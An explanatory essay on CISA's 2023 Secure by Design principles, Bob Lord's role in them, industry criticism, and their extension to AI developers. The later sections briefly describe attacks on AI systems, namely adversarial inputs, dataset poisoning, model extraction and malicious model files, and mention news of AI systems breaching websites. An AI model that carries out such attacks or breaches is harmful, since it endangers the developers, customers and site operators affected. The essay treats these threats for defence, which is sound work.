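# Bob Lord and CISA's 2023 Secure by Design principles as a basis for AI security

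## What is the 2023 Secure by Design guidance, and what part did Bob Lord play?

Secure by Design is an initiative of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates the defence of the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattack. CISA has used it since 2023 to press software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. The initiative's central text is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide that CISA published with nine partners on 13 April 2023. CISA reissued it that October in a longer edition that extended the guide to makers of artificial intelligence. Bob Lord, then a senior technical adviser at CISA and earlier the head of information security at Yahoo, helped lead the work.

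The guide starts from the complaint that customers do too much of the work of keeping software secure. A manufacturer, the agencies' term for any company that makes software, ships a product with flaws that someone finds after customers are already using it. The manufacturer writes a patch, which every customer has to install at its own expense, while also watching its systems for intruders and working through the product's security settings. CISA and its partners called this a "vicious cycle" and pointed to hospitals that had cancelled surgeries and diverted patients after breaches. They also doubted that customers could keep up, because their IT staff often have too much else to do.

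The agencies call a product *secure by design* if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against malicious people getting into devices, data and connected infrastructure. Under their definition, the manufacturer must also make customers' security a core business goal before development starts. The protection need only be reasonable, and the agencies concede that such products will still have vulnerabilities. They hope that many vulnerabilities share a few root causes. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into, say, a login form and the program runs it. Programmers who use parameterised queries, which keep the user's text apart from the command, remove this whole vulnerability class, or family of related flaws, without hunting for each flaw separately.

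The agencies treat *secure by default* as one form of secure by design. A product that is secure by default resists common attacks as delivered, with little or no configuration, and the manufacturer does not charge extra for the security features. Customers may still switch a protection off, but the product should make the risk clear to them. The agencies compare these protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

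Both editions refer to "safety" and "safer" technology, but a footnote limits the meaning to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. This is much narrower than what people usually mean by AI safety. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without having been attacked, the failure may be serious, but it is not a safety failure in the guide's sense.

### The two editions

In *Secure by Design*, a summary for the Open Source Security Foundation, David Wheeler (2023) counted 14 pages in the first edition of the guidance and 36 in the second. CISA's partners in April were the National Security Agency, the FBI and seven cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In October, CISA announced that eight more partners had joined, bringing the total to 17. One was a network of government incident response teams from across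 the Americas, and the rest came from the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and South Korea.

Much of the extra length came from feedback on the first edition. Hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations sent comments, most often asking for more detail on the guide's three principles: that manufacturers should own their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable, and lead the effort from the top of the company. The October text of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* has nine pages on ownership of customer security outcomes, up from two sentences in April. Most of those pages cover how a company can demonstrate that it follows the principle.

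The agencies also strengthened some of the wording between April and October, going from describing security as "closer to the standard every customer should expect" to calling it "a right". They put more emphasis on buyers questioning vendors before signing a contract, and acknowledged that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow much of the guide. In a new paragraph that Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) highlighted, they wrote that the principles cover AI systems and models, though some of the practices may need changing.

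Neither edition is legally binding. The agencies "urge", "encourage" and "recommend", and the law firm ZwillGen, summarising the guide for clients, called its contents voluntary guidelines. The agencies cited the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act as reflecting the same view of product security, but that is separate legislation and does not make the guide binding. CISA had to rely on persuasion, and hoped that large customers would start to ask for the same things.

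### Who was behind it

The guide names no authors, so evidence of Lord's role has to come from other sources. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, not Lord, presented the earliest public version of the principles in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in early 2023. She set out three principles for manufacturers in close to their final form and said the agency was still working on them.

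A week after the guide appeared, CISA posted a piece by three of its staff, who give only their first names, Bob, Jack and Grant. Bob has been a chief information security officer at both large technology companies and organisations short of money, which fits Lord's career. Jack is a security researcher who has found vulnerabilities at some of the world's biggest companies, and is almost certainly Jack Cable, the adviser who gave talks with Lord that year. They write, "We developed three principles", but "we" may not mean the three of them, because elsewhere in the post it means CISA as a whole, and once the entire nation. Still, CISA chose them to explain the principles, and they write as people involved in the drafting.

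CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* named Lord and his colleague Lauren Zabierek as two of the initiative's chief architects, and said Lord headed it soon after he arrived in 2022. Zabierek joined in 2023. Lawfare's podcast episode *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design* featured Lord, Zabierek and Cable as the people working on the idea inside the agency. In May 2025, after both Lord and Cable had left or announced their departures, CISA's *Secure by Design* web page still directed newcomers to a talk by the two men. Lord has said that the work "was never a solo effort" and credited hundreds of people. He therefore seems to have been a chief architect of the initiative rather than its sole author.

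Lord's earlier jobs help to explain what he wanted from the guide. He worked on early internet cryptography at Netscape, and according to CISA's short biography, *Bob Lord* (2023), he was Twitter's first security hire and later Yahoo's chief information security officer. From 2018 to 2021 he ran security for the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, which Russian hackers had breached in 2016. The Record's *CISA names former DNC official as a senior advisor* credits him with rebuilding its defences, in part by training staff and state parties to spot attacks. In much of this work, he was on the customer's side of the arrangement that the guide criticises. In the staff post, Lord concludes from his career that even relatively well-resourced organisations struggle to configure big manufacturers' products securely. CISA (2022) announced his appointment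 on 25 April 2022.

### Incentives, and cars before seatbelts

Lord's central claim is that insecure software is a problem of incentives. According to the notes for 1Password's podcast interview *Bob Lord on Hacklore, Secure By Design, and Why Incentives Matter*, he starts by asking why the industry keeps shipping a long list of common defects it already knows how to prevent. If lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle, more technical guidance will not help much.

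In their staff post of April 2023, Bob, Jack and Grant list several things that make software hard to secure, including customers' appetite for new features, unvetted components, and the need to stay compatible with old versions. They argue that economic incentives affect all of these. A manufacturer pays for delaying a release to remove flaws, but others bear most of the cost if it ships early and attackers get in. In *Secure by Design*, an article about an interview with Lord and Zabierek, Sarah Huard traces this to licence agreements in which software companies disclaim any warranty and rule out lawsuits.

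Others had reached the same diagnosis. In *What Will It Take?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) argued that cybersecurity would not improve until economic incentives changed, and that these would not change until voters made politicians care. His view is more pessimistic than CISA's because it implies that a voluntary guide can do little.

Lord compares software to cars before seatbelts. Carmakers once competed on looks and lifestyle. Buyers did not know what safety features to ask for, and manufacturers had little reason to offer any until norms, regulation and accountability shifted. TechTarget's *CISA shares 'secure by design' plan for US tech ecosystem* (2023) reported that Lord and Cable built a talk at the Black Hat security conference around the comparison. The talk took its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the American car industry. One of Lord's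 examples is the Chevrolet Corvair, which had a reputation for flipping over in tight turns. According to Huard, the remedy was an optional part that owners could order from a magazine and bolt on themselves. Lord sees today's software customers in much the same position, because they add security after buying the product.

Easterly used the same history in her speech. She argued that people in the first half of the twentieth century blamed car accidents on bad drivers, much as they now blame a company for not installing a patch. Hardly anyone, she said, asks why the product needed so many patches.

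The comparison with car safety is imperfect because break-ins, unlike most crashes, are deliberate. A seatbelt protects against forces that stay the same whatever the carmaker does, but an attacker who finds one way in closed will look for another. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on testing its product once against a fixed hazard, and the agencies acknowledge this by asking for designs that allow for an evolving threat.

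I would not expect this to sink the argument, because it depends on what attackers actually do.

Easterly observed that intruders reuse the same techniques against one organisation after another because victims rarely report what happened to them. Jack writes in the staff post that most of the attacks and vulnerabilities he has seen belonged to classes that decades-old methods could have prevented. If they are right, most attackers have no need to adapt and so do not. Removing the common classes of vulnerability would force them to adapt, which would take time and money. Some would manage it, the best-funded probably without much trouble, so the gain may be smaller and less lasting than the gain from seatbelts.

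The attacker's role also makes it harder to decide who should pay for a breach. In *On Software Liabilities*, Schneier (2024) divides responsibility among the attacker, the network owner and the software vendor. He objects that the network owner now bears all of the cost, but he would not put all of the liability on any one party. Car accidents offer a useful precedent, because courts already divide the blame when several drivers, several vehicles, bad weather and a badly designed road are involved. Schneier sees no reason they could not do the same for software.

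The comparison with cars is weaker on evidence. Cable told the Black Hat audience that the software industry lacks the data that carmakers have, so nobody knows how attacks are changing over time or what their root causes are. He hoped that a new federal law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, would start to provide that data. Without it, CISA could not show that a given design change prevents harm, as one can for seatbelts with crash statistics.

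Car deaths were plain to see, but Haft of the Spear's *We Build What We Value* argues that insecure software has caused so few casualties that the risk may be much smaller than security people think. It also argues that ordinary buyers do not care enough to demand anything better, and that governments should use tax incentives and rebates to change manufacturers' financial calculations. Easterly partly answers this in her speech, arguing that the harm is hard to measure because it is spread over many victims and a long time, as when a school district closes or a hospital sends a patient elsewhere. She may well be right, but harm that is hard to measure is also hard to campaign on, so the doubt about public demand remains even if the risk is larger than the article suggests.

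Lord's own account of the car industry raises a further difficulty for the guide. He says carmakers changed when norms, regulation and accountability changed. CISA's guide could influence norms but had no legal means of imposing regulation or accountability. Easterly knew this and wanted legislation to stop manufacturers from disclaiming liability by contract and to give companies that develop their software securely protection from lawsuits, though she called regulation a useful tool but no panacea. In a later blog post, *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, she stressed how much sustained investment and coordination the improvements in car safety had taken.

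### After CISA

Lord and Zabierek announced on 21 April 2025 that they were leaving CISA. Neither gave a reason. Livesay (2025) reported the news the same day in *CISA loses secure by design leaders among voluntary departures*. The Trump administration was making severe cuts to the agency's staff and resources at the time, but saying that the cuts drove the two out would be guesswork. Cable had already left in January, so within four months the initiative had lost all three advisers who had explained it in public.

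CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, thanked Lord and Zabierek and said that the agency remained committed to the principles as its approach evolved. In May, Friedman (2025) reported in *Secure by design remains of interest to cyber officials and lawmakers* that both Bean and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had publicly backed the work, but that its direction remained uncertain.

Lord had promised to keep contributing after a short break. By late July, MeriTalk reported, he had joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, as senior vice president for digital security strategy, and Zabierek had joined with him. In November 2025 he launched Hacklore.org, a website against outdated security advice, with an open letter signed by more than 80 security professionals, including Easterly. The signers object to warnings such as never to scan QR codes or charge a phone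 from a public USB port. This relates fairly closely to his work at CISA, since people have limited time for security and bad advice uses it up. The signers also ask software makers to adopt secure by design and secure by default.

CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths* described Hacklore as a personal project and reported that Lord was at the institute that November. He was still signing The Hacklore Newsletter in spring 2026. Huard's article, last updated in September 2026, mentions his work on Hacklore and his former post at CISA but doesn't name a current employer.

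## What do the three principles ask of a software maker?

In the October 2023 edition, CISA and its partners explain each principle and list ways a manufacturer can show that it follows the principle. Most of these produce something outsiders can inspect, such as a published statistic, a policy or the name of a responsible executive. The agencies call this "show, rather than tell". They don't think any single document proves much, and they expect few manufacturers to do everything on the list at first.

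### Ownership of customer security outcomes

The agencies want manufacturers to judge themselves by how secure their customers are in practice, and not only by the effort and money they put in. Suppose a manufacturer with 10,000 customers finds a serious flaw, writes a patch and announces it, but only 30% of the customers install it. The manufacturer has done its job if judged by effort, but 7,000 customers remain exposed. In terms of customer security it has mostly failed, and it needs to find out why so many customers did not update.

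The agencies say customers are reluctant to upgrade partly because they fear an upgrade will break something they rely on. They suggest that manufacturers provide tools to make upgrading less risky, and free licences so that customers can try a new version in a test environment. The Open Source Security Foundation agreed that reluctance to upgrade is a problem. It cited research on open-source software which found that in 96% of cases where someone uses a vulnerable version, the developers have already released a fix. It partly blamed developers who make needless changes that are incompatible with older versions. This criticism is in tension with the agencies' advice to remove insecure old features even when doing so breaks things for customers. Both can be right, but a manufacturer that often breaks things for other reasons will find it harder to get customers to accept the changes that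 matter for security.

Ownership covers application hardening, security features and default settings. Application hardening means making the program harder to attack, for instance by checking what users type in. Security features let customers protect themselves. One example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Default settings are the ones customers get if they change nothing. The agencies ask manufacturers to consider all three together, which makes sense because a good feature that ships switched off protects few people.

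On application hardening, the agencies complain that manufacturers often fix only the reported flaw and leave similar ones in place. Suppose 40 code paths in a product are open to SQL injection and a researcher reports one. Fixing it leaves 39, and attackers who study the fix will know what to look for. If the manufacturer uses a safe query library throughout the product, it removes the whole class of vulnerability. Customers then have one update to install instead of as many as 40, which matters a good deal if only 30% of them install any given patch.

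CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) applied this reasoning to a case in which attackers had exploited such flaws in a file transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. The agencies noted that MySQL, a widely used database, had offered a way to eliminate the flaw since 2004. Some programmers try to clean up the user's text instead, but the agencies call that brittle and say attackers can often get around it. A safe library works only if every programmer uses it, so the agencies want manufacturers to make it standard and to check for unsafe queries whenever someone submits new code.

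SQL injection is relatively easy to eliminate because the remedy is old, well understood and close to complete. Memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, are much harder to eliminate. The agencies recommend languages that prevent them, such as Rust and Java. OpenSSF supported this recommendation but noted that tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of lines of code are written in C and C++, which do not prevent these errors, and that rewriting all of it is unaffordable. The agencies had already softened their position on the usual protections for old code. In April CISA and its partners described these protections as insufficient to count as secure by design, but in October they accepted that they "may be helpful shorter-term tactics".

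The agencies put responsibility on manufacturers largely because there are relatively few of them, and an improvement that one makes reaches all of its customers. If the work stays with customers, millions of organisations have to repeat it, many of them short of expertise, money and time. The agencies say the industry needs "more secure products, not more security products", since customers left with this work also buy further products to protect the ones they already have.

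Trade bodies replied that this gives customers too little responsibility. BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, argued that software producers cannot control many incidents, such as those caused by a customer's employees or by hackers working for a foreign state. It complained that the agencies were telling customers they were no longer responsible for security. *Tech group urges CISA to consider promoting secure software deployment* (Livesay, 2024) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council made a milder version of this argument. The council wanted CISA to promote products that are "secure by operation" as well as by design, because the setting in which a customer runs a product matters as much as its design.

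BSA overstates what the agencies wrote. The agencies say that the burden should not fall "solely" on the customer, and they include two pages of recommendations for customers. BSA is right that no manufacturer can guarantee a security outcome, but manufacturers control nearly everything on the agencies' list, including field tests of how customers set up the product and whether its protections resist attacks. Ownership is best read as measuring customers' security outcomes and changing the product when those outcomes are bad.

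### Hardening guides and loosening guides

Many manufacturers ship a product with weak settings and a hardening guide, which leaves the customer to make it safe. The agencies criticize these guides for several reasons. Many customers do not know they exist. Some are hard to find, and others assume a lot of security experience or even require the customer to write extra software. Their writers do not always understand how attackers work, so a customer may follow the instructions and still not be safe. A hardening guide can also help attackers, because it in effect lists the product's insecure defaults.

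The agencies want manufacturers to reverse the arrangement by making products secure by default and supplying a *loosening guide* instead, which explains which settings a customer might want to relax and what risk each change brings. The customer's senior executives can then weigh that risk against the needs of the business. I think by far the best argument for the change is that it protects customers who read nothing, whom the old arrangement leaves unprotected.

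Lord also argued this in a blog post with Eric Goldstein, then the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, which Fox quotes in *CISA launches Secure by Design Alerts*. They wrote that when customers routinely miss the right settings, the manufacturer should make those settings the default rather than offer "stronger advice to customers in 'hardening guides'". The agencies also want warnings inside the product. For example, if an administrator has not turned on multi-factor authentication, the product could prompt them to acknowledge this at every login, or even disable some functions until they turn it on.

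OpenSSF agreed that nobody can still defend selling routers with the password "admin" and a guide suggesting that the buyer change it, but it doubted that every instruction either hardens or loosens a product. Instructions for connecting a product to the buyer's own logging system, which the manufacturer often can't identify in advance, do neither. Customers in critical environments may also need more protection than a sensible default gives. The agencies allow for some of this. They would like loosening guides to replace hardening guides, but they also offer the more modest goal of shortening hardening guides with each version by building the most important steps into the product.

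### Charging extra for security

The agencies ask manufacturers to promise publicly never to charge for security or privacy features. Two of their examples are security logs, which record events such as logins and help investigators reconstruct an attack, and single sign-on, which lets staff reach many applications through one account. Customers may not see the value of logs until after a break-in, when it is too late to start keeping them, so the agencies want logs to be free and switched on from the start.

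Manufacturers often reserve single sign-on for their more expensive plans, a practice that critics call the "SSO tax". CISA spoke to vendors and small firms for *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) and found that such plans typically cost more per user and require a minimum number of users. Many small firms stay on the cheaper plan and track passwords in spreadsheets. But CISA also found that small firms often lack the time and technical knowledge to set up single sign-on, so dropping the surcharge would remove only one obstacle.

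Some manufacturers defend the surcharge by saying that few customers ask for these features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies answer that every feature costs money to maintain, and that customers who do not understand what a feature does will not ask for it. Few manufacturers charge extra for keeping a service running or for not corrupting the customer's data; they include those costs in the price that everyone pays.

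BSA objected that companies had spent millions developing these technologies and would have less reason to invent new ones if they could not charge for them. It proposed that industry and government agree on a baseline of security technologies that every product would have to include. This is close to regulation, which is surprising from a trade body, and would go further than anything in CISA's voluntary guide. It would also address much of the agencies' concern, because they do not mind manufacturers recovering the cost through the general price. BSA and the agencies would still disagree about new inventions, which BSA's members would presumably like to sell separately at first. The agencies' "never" allows no exceptions, and they don't explain how a small company that invents a costly protection should pay for it.

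### Radical transparency

Manufacturers rarely publish details of how they develop software or how well their protections hold up against real attackers, so each has to learn product security largely on its own. In CISA's staff post of April 2023, Bob, Jack and Grant add that companies keep failures and near misses to themselves, so others can't learn from them. The agencies hope that openness will let smaller manufacturers learn from more experienced ones and let buyers compare products on security as well as price and features. They call this transparency "radical" because they expect it to feel uncomfortable.

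Some of the evidence is about how customers use the product. A manufacturer might publish the share of customers who have turned on multi-factor authentication, the share who run the latest version, and the number of accounts with unused privileges. In the invented patch example, it would have to publish the 30%. Other evidence is about the manufacturer itself, including how its staff log in and which secure development practices it follows. The agencies also want a high-level threat model, a written account of what the designers are trying to protect and from whom.

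Secure by Design calls for complete CVE records, the public entries for individual vulnerabilities. Its main emphasis is on the field that identifies the type of flaw, using a code from a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). If every manufacturer filled it in correctly, researchers could see which types of vulnerability were most common and whether a company was eliminating them. OpenSSF wanted to make the field compulsory. One of its participants had also proposed adding "insecure default" to the catalogue, so that people could record unsafe default settings as vulnerabilities.

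A manufacturer's CVE count depends on how many flaws its products have, how hard people look for them, and whether the company reports what they find, so a high count does not necessarily mean a worse manufacturer. The agencies warn against holding a high count against a company, and note that the count may rise at first when a company begins to search its old code thoroughly. The manufacturer should therefore publish an analysis of its past vulnerabilities and of what it did about each class. A class that recurs year after year is much stronger evidence of a problem than a high total.

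A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, and the agencies would extend it to the data and models in AI systems. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, customers can check the list to see whether they are affected. The agencies also ask for a vulnerability disclosure policy that permits outside researchers to test every product, protects them from legal action if they follow it, and lets them publish their findings after a set time. Finally, they ask a company whose own systems were attacked to disclose the attack and what it changed afterwards. They have in mind cases where intruders tampered with the process that turns source code into a finished product.

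Many people in the industry fear that publishing all this would give attackers a roadmap. The agencies reply that attackers "are doing just fine" without one, and that openness helps defenders more. They call the evidence for this overwhelming but cite none. BSA accepted that skilled attackers already succeed, but worried that published details would help those with less skill and funding. It suggested sharing an SBOM with the people who need it, without publishing it.

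The agencies' reply is incomplete, and they undercut it themselves when they warn that hardening guides can serve as a roadmap for adversaries. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between the kinds of information a manufacturer publishes. A hardening guide points to weaknesses that remain in many customers' systems. A record of a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed is less useful to attackers, though it can still help them until customers install the patch. A statistic about multi-factor authentication is hardly any use to them. SBOMs are a harder case, because they could show an attacker which products contain a component with a newly found flaw. But the two sides are closer on SBOMs than they sound, because the guide's heading is "Publish Software Bills of Materials" while the text beneath it asks only that manufacturers make them available to customers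 and users.

BSA also objected that a company publishing how many of its customers use multi-factor authentication is reporting on its customers, not itself. However, the agencies ask only for aggregate figures, and under the ownership principle those figures partly measure the manufacturer's own work. ACT | The App Association (2024), which represents small technology companies, supported the idea and asked CISA to publish such statistics itself at least once a year.

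### Leading from the top

In April 2023, CISA and its partners worded this principle as "Build organizational structure and leadership to achieve these goals". In October they gave it the blunter title "Lead from the Top", which mainly changed the emphasis. The older wording remains in their one-page summary of the principles, and CISA and the FBI used it again in March 2024.

The agencies argue that a product's security depends on decisions made well before anyone designs it, such as what the company rewards and how it balances safety against speed. Engineers have little power over these decisions. A team may know that it should replace an unsafe component throughout a product, but it cannot decide on its own to spend six months doing so.

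The agencies think "executive buy-in" is too weak a phrase because it implies that someone lower down had to sell the idea to executives, who might later change their minds. The agencies want business leaders to run the work themselves, as they would any other part of the business. Bob, Jack and Grant had already made the point in CISA's staff post in April: "The mandate for security quality must come from the top".

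Some readers of the first edition asked whether a company that already followed the other two principles needed this one. The agencies answer with a passage from *Juran on Quality by Design* (1992), by the industrial quality expert J. M. Juran. He wrote that in companies that became leaders in quality, senior managers had personally guided the effort, and added, "I am not aware of any exceptions". The agencies regard security as part of product quality, so they expect the same to hold for software.

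The passage is one expert's testimony about companies that succeeded. It supports the view that leadership from the top is necessary, which is what the agencies needed to show, but it doesn't show how many companies had committed managers and failed anyway. It also may not apply to software security. Buyers soon notice a car that keeps breaking down, but poor security can go unnoticed for years, so managers may feel less pressure to stay committed.

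To demonstrate the principle, a manufacturer would publicly name a senior business executive responsible for secure by design and give that person real influence over spending on the product. It would describe the programme in its annual financial report, as carmakers commonly describe their work on passenger safety. Its board would receive regular reports on how the product affects customers' security. Boards usually hear about threats to the company's own systems instead. The company would also consider customer security in decisions about hiring, promotion and pay, for sales and legal staff as well as programmers.

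The agencies warn against perverse incentives but give no example. One would be a bonus for keeping the number of CVE records low, which would reward staff for not looking for vulnerabilities.

BSA was very critical elsewhere, but it thought this principle might be the most important of the three and asked CISA to expand it. OpenSSF wanted governments to follow it too by merging their many overlapping guides into fewer documents.

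### What the industry asked CISA to change

In December 2023, CISA invited comments on the guide, with a deadline of 20 February 2024. In its *Request for Information on Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published in the Federal Register, CISA asked what secure by design practices cost, which work best and how to measure their effect. It also asked how manufacturers choose between patching single flaws and removing a whole class of them. The agencies had assured manufacturers that the work would lower maintenance costs in the long run, but CISA was still seeking cost figures.

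Trade bodies most often asked for closer alignment with the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of high-level practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents roughly 375 companies, supported CISA's aims but argued that competing principles would be counterproductive. NIST had consulted widely on its framework, and many American firms already used it. SIIA also preferred flexible principles to specific controls, which it feared would soon become obsolete. It considered memory-safe languages promising but counted them as a control and wanted them left out of any standard framework.

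Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Coalition to Reduce Cyber Risk, went further and asked CISA to base the whole initiative on the SSDF. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Industry Coalitions Push for NIST's Secure Software Development Framework*, the Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the guide to state that its principles came "directly from SSDF". Both groups were also disappointed that CISA had secured foreign governments' agreement before formally consulting industry, and they asked how it could now change the text without going back to all of those partners.

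The guide already relied quite heavily on the SSDF. In both editions, eight of the twelve secure by design tactics, including code review, parameterised queries and SBOMs, cite specific SSDF practices. In October, CISA and its partners encouraged manufacturers to publish a statement of which SSDF practices they follow. Companies that had adopted the SSDF would therefore have found much of the technical advice familiar.

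The statement that the Cybersecurity Coalition wanted would still have been misleading. The agencies cite no SSDF practice for free single sign-on, loosening guides or bonuses tied to customer security, which are the parts of the guide that would do most to change how a software company makes money. They also say outright that a sound development process is not enough, because a manufacturer must also protect its own systems from intruders. More fundamentally, a company could follow every practice in the framework and still have 7,000 customers exposed. Reducing the guide to the SSDF would have removed much of its emphasis on customer security outcomes.

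SIIA suggested that CISA review recurring vulnerabilities whenever it buys software, because companies often vouch for protections they cannot guarantee. This could have strengthened the guide. Checking whether the same class of vulnerability keeps returning shows a buyer the supplier's results, and the risk of losing a government contract gives the supplier a reason to care about them.

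## Why did CISA and Lord say the principles apply to AI developers?

CISA and its partners covered AI in one short paragraph near the front of the October 2023 edition. They accepted that some practices might need to change for AI, but wrote that "fundamental security practices still apply" and that the three principles "apply to all AI systems".

The agencies could say the principles apply to AI developers because principles depend less on a particular technology than practices do. A conventional software manufacturer repairs a flaw by correcting the faulty code. An AI developer often can't, because a model's behaviour comes from training on data and there may be no faulty line to correct, so it may have to retrain the model or put a filter around it. But the principle that a manufacturer should take responsibility for its customers' security applies however the flaw is repaired.

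The agencies made one such modification themselves when they extended their advice on SBOMs to data and models. If an attacker slips false examples into a public dataset so that models trained on it will make a particular mistake, a customer needs to know whether its supplier used that dataset. A list of code libraries does not include that information.

### The argument that AI is software

The October paragraph contains hardly any argument, but two of Lord's colleagues had set out the reasons that August. Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that all software must be secure by design. The October paragraph probably drew on their post, since the sentence about fundamental practices is nearly the same in both. The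 argument is Lai and Spring's rather than Lord's, since he did not sign the post.

Their first premise is that AI is software. They complain that people discuss AI with a good deal of mysticism, and they describe machine learning as "fancy data processing" that uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. They accept that this makes it very powerful. The premise is hard to dispute as a description of a whole AI product, because ordinary programs load the model, ordinary servers run it, and users log in through ordinary websites.

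The second premise is that software must be secure by design, in CISA's usual sense. Lai and Spring name ten areas, from data management to retiring old systems, where AI engineers should follow practices that other software engineers already expect of each other. They think AI engineers have neglected these practices and built up too much technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. They call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt and expect the rush to adopt it to make shortcuts more tempting. Their argument is close to Lord's about incentives, with AI as a case where the pressure to ship early is unusually strong.

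Lai and Spring need a third premise to show that ordinary security should come before work on the model's own weaknesses. It is that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can do so by breaking into the system around it. One of their examples is software that monitors security cameras. A burglar might carry an adversarial input, a pattern designed to make the model fail to recognise him as a person. He might also exploit a well-known flaw in the server to replace the model or delete its alerts. Breaking into the server requires no knowledge of machine learning, and attackers have been doing it for decades. A camera company that spent its whole security budget on defending against adversarial inputs and left the server unpatched would be wasting the money.

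Lai and Spring conclude that flaws specific to AI matter mainly when the system is "otherwise secure". This is quite a good argument about what to do first, if the attacker can reach the server and compromise it at least as easily as fool the model. A burglar who can walk past the camera but can't get into the network can only use the pattern to fool the model. The argument also gets weaker as developers follow the advice, because each ordinary flaw they fix makes the model a more attractive target by comparison.

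Lai and Spring concede that adversarial inputs remain a distinct problem. They see a conceptual resemblance to the failure to check what users enter, which has a code in the CWE catalogue, but call the two problems "practically different". A programmer can define a valid date and reject everything else, but nobody can write a similar rule for every photograph of a person in an odd jumper. Lai and Spring treat secure by design as a foundation on which other protections depend, so their argument implies that the principles are necessary for AI security but leaves open what else is needed.

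Most of Lai and Spring's practical requests are modest. They want AI engineers to use CVE identifiers, so that customers can look up a flaw in an AI product as they would a flaw in a web browser. They want SBOMs to list models and their dependencies, including data. They also want safer handling of model files. Some file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a person who downloads a free model may be running a stranger's program. Lai and Spring ask developers to make the software that reads these files block such code, and to write that software in a memory-safe language.

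Lai and Spring are much more demanding about who may use a model. They suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, because attackers can sometimes recover that data by querying the model. If a hospital trained a model on patient records, only staff with permission to read those records could use it. A company that trained a model on its customers' private documents could not offer it to the public. Few of the guide's recommendations for ordinary software would limit a business this much.

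People still make the general argument. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) responded to a run of news stories about AI systems breaching websites. They argued that the problem feels new but established security practices already address it. In those stories, however, AI systems carried out the attacks, whereas Lai and Spring were mainly worried about attacks on AI systems. The people who run a breached website may not be the AI developer's customers, so a duty to protect customers does not obviously cover them.

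### Advice for each stage of an AI system's life

In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published joint guidelines for developing AI systems securely. CISA announced that 23 cybersecurity organisations had endorsed the guidelines, which cover all types of AI system, not only the most capable "frontier" models. In the NCSC's announcement, Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US homeland security secretary, called them "an historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers. The NSA, which helped write the guidelines, advised developers to use them as a supplement to general cybersecurity practice.

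The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published the text on its website. The agencies restate the three principles as their priorities, then give advice for four stages of a system's life.

At the design stage, the developer first checks that the task needs AI. It then considers how users and society would be affected if an attacker took over the AI component or if the component "behaves unexpectedly". Unexpected behavior can occur without an attacker, so the agencies were already looking slightly beyond the October guide's definition of safety. If the component can change files or send its output to other systems, the developer restricts what it may do and, where necessary, adds fail-safes outside the model. Riskier capabilities stay off until a user turns them on. The developer also treats any model from another company as untrusted code, scanning it and running it in isolation.

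During development, the company holds its model and data suppliers to the same standards as its other software suppliers, and has an alternative ready for its most important systems. It records where the training data came from, what the system is for and how it might fail. It tracks its prompts as well as its code, because the standing instructions it gives a model also affect how the product behaves. The agencies expect technical debt to be high, since AI developers work fast and have few established protocols.

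Before deployment, the developer has to protect the model from attackers who might steal its weights, the numbers it learns in training, or send it enough questions to build an imitation. As soon as training ends, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so that users can later check that they have the genuine model. It releases the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. It also gives customers audit logs at no extra charge. The agencies would ideally have developers make the most secure setting the only one available. This is stricter than the October guide, which lets customers relax a protection once they understand the risk.

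Once the system is in use, the developer monitors it, manages updates and shares what it learns with others.

Most of this advice would be familiar to a conventional software company, which supports Lai and Spring's claim that the fundamentals carry over. The advice on training data, copying a model by questioning it, and actions a model can trigger is newer, and it is also the vaguest. The agencies ask for "appropriate restrictions" on a model's actions and "effective guardrails" around its outputs "if necessary", so a developer could do fairly little and still believe it had complied.

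### When one company makes the model and another makes the product

In the simplest arrangement, a provider builds and runs the AI system and a user types questions into it. The agencies say this is becoming less common because providers increasingly build on other companies' models, data and services. Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model to build an assistant that books medical appointments, and a hospital buys the assistant. The hospital can't inspect the model, and the second company can inspect only a little of it.

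The agencies make the company that trained a model responsible for the security of everyone further down the chain, because users, including companies that build on someone else's model, usually lack the information or expertise to judge the risks. They had made much the same argument for having ordinary software makers take over work from their customers. In their view, the model's maker should build in protections and make the most secure settings the default. If it cannot remove a risk, it should tell those downstream what they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on using the model securely.

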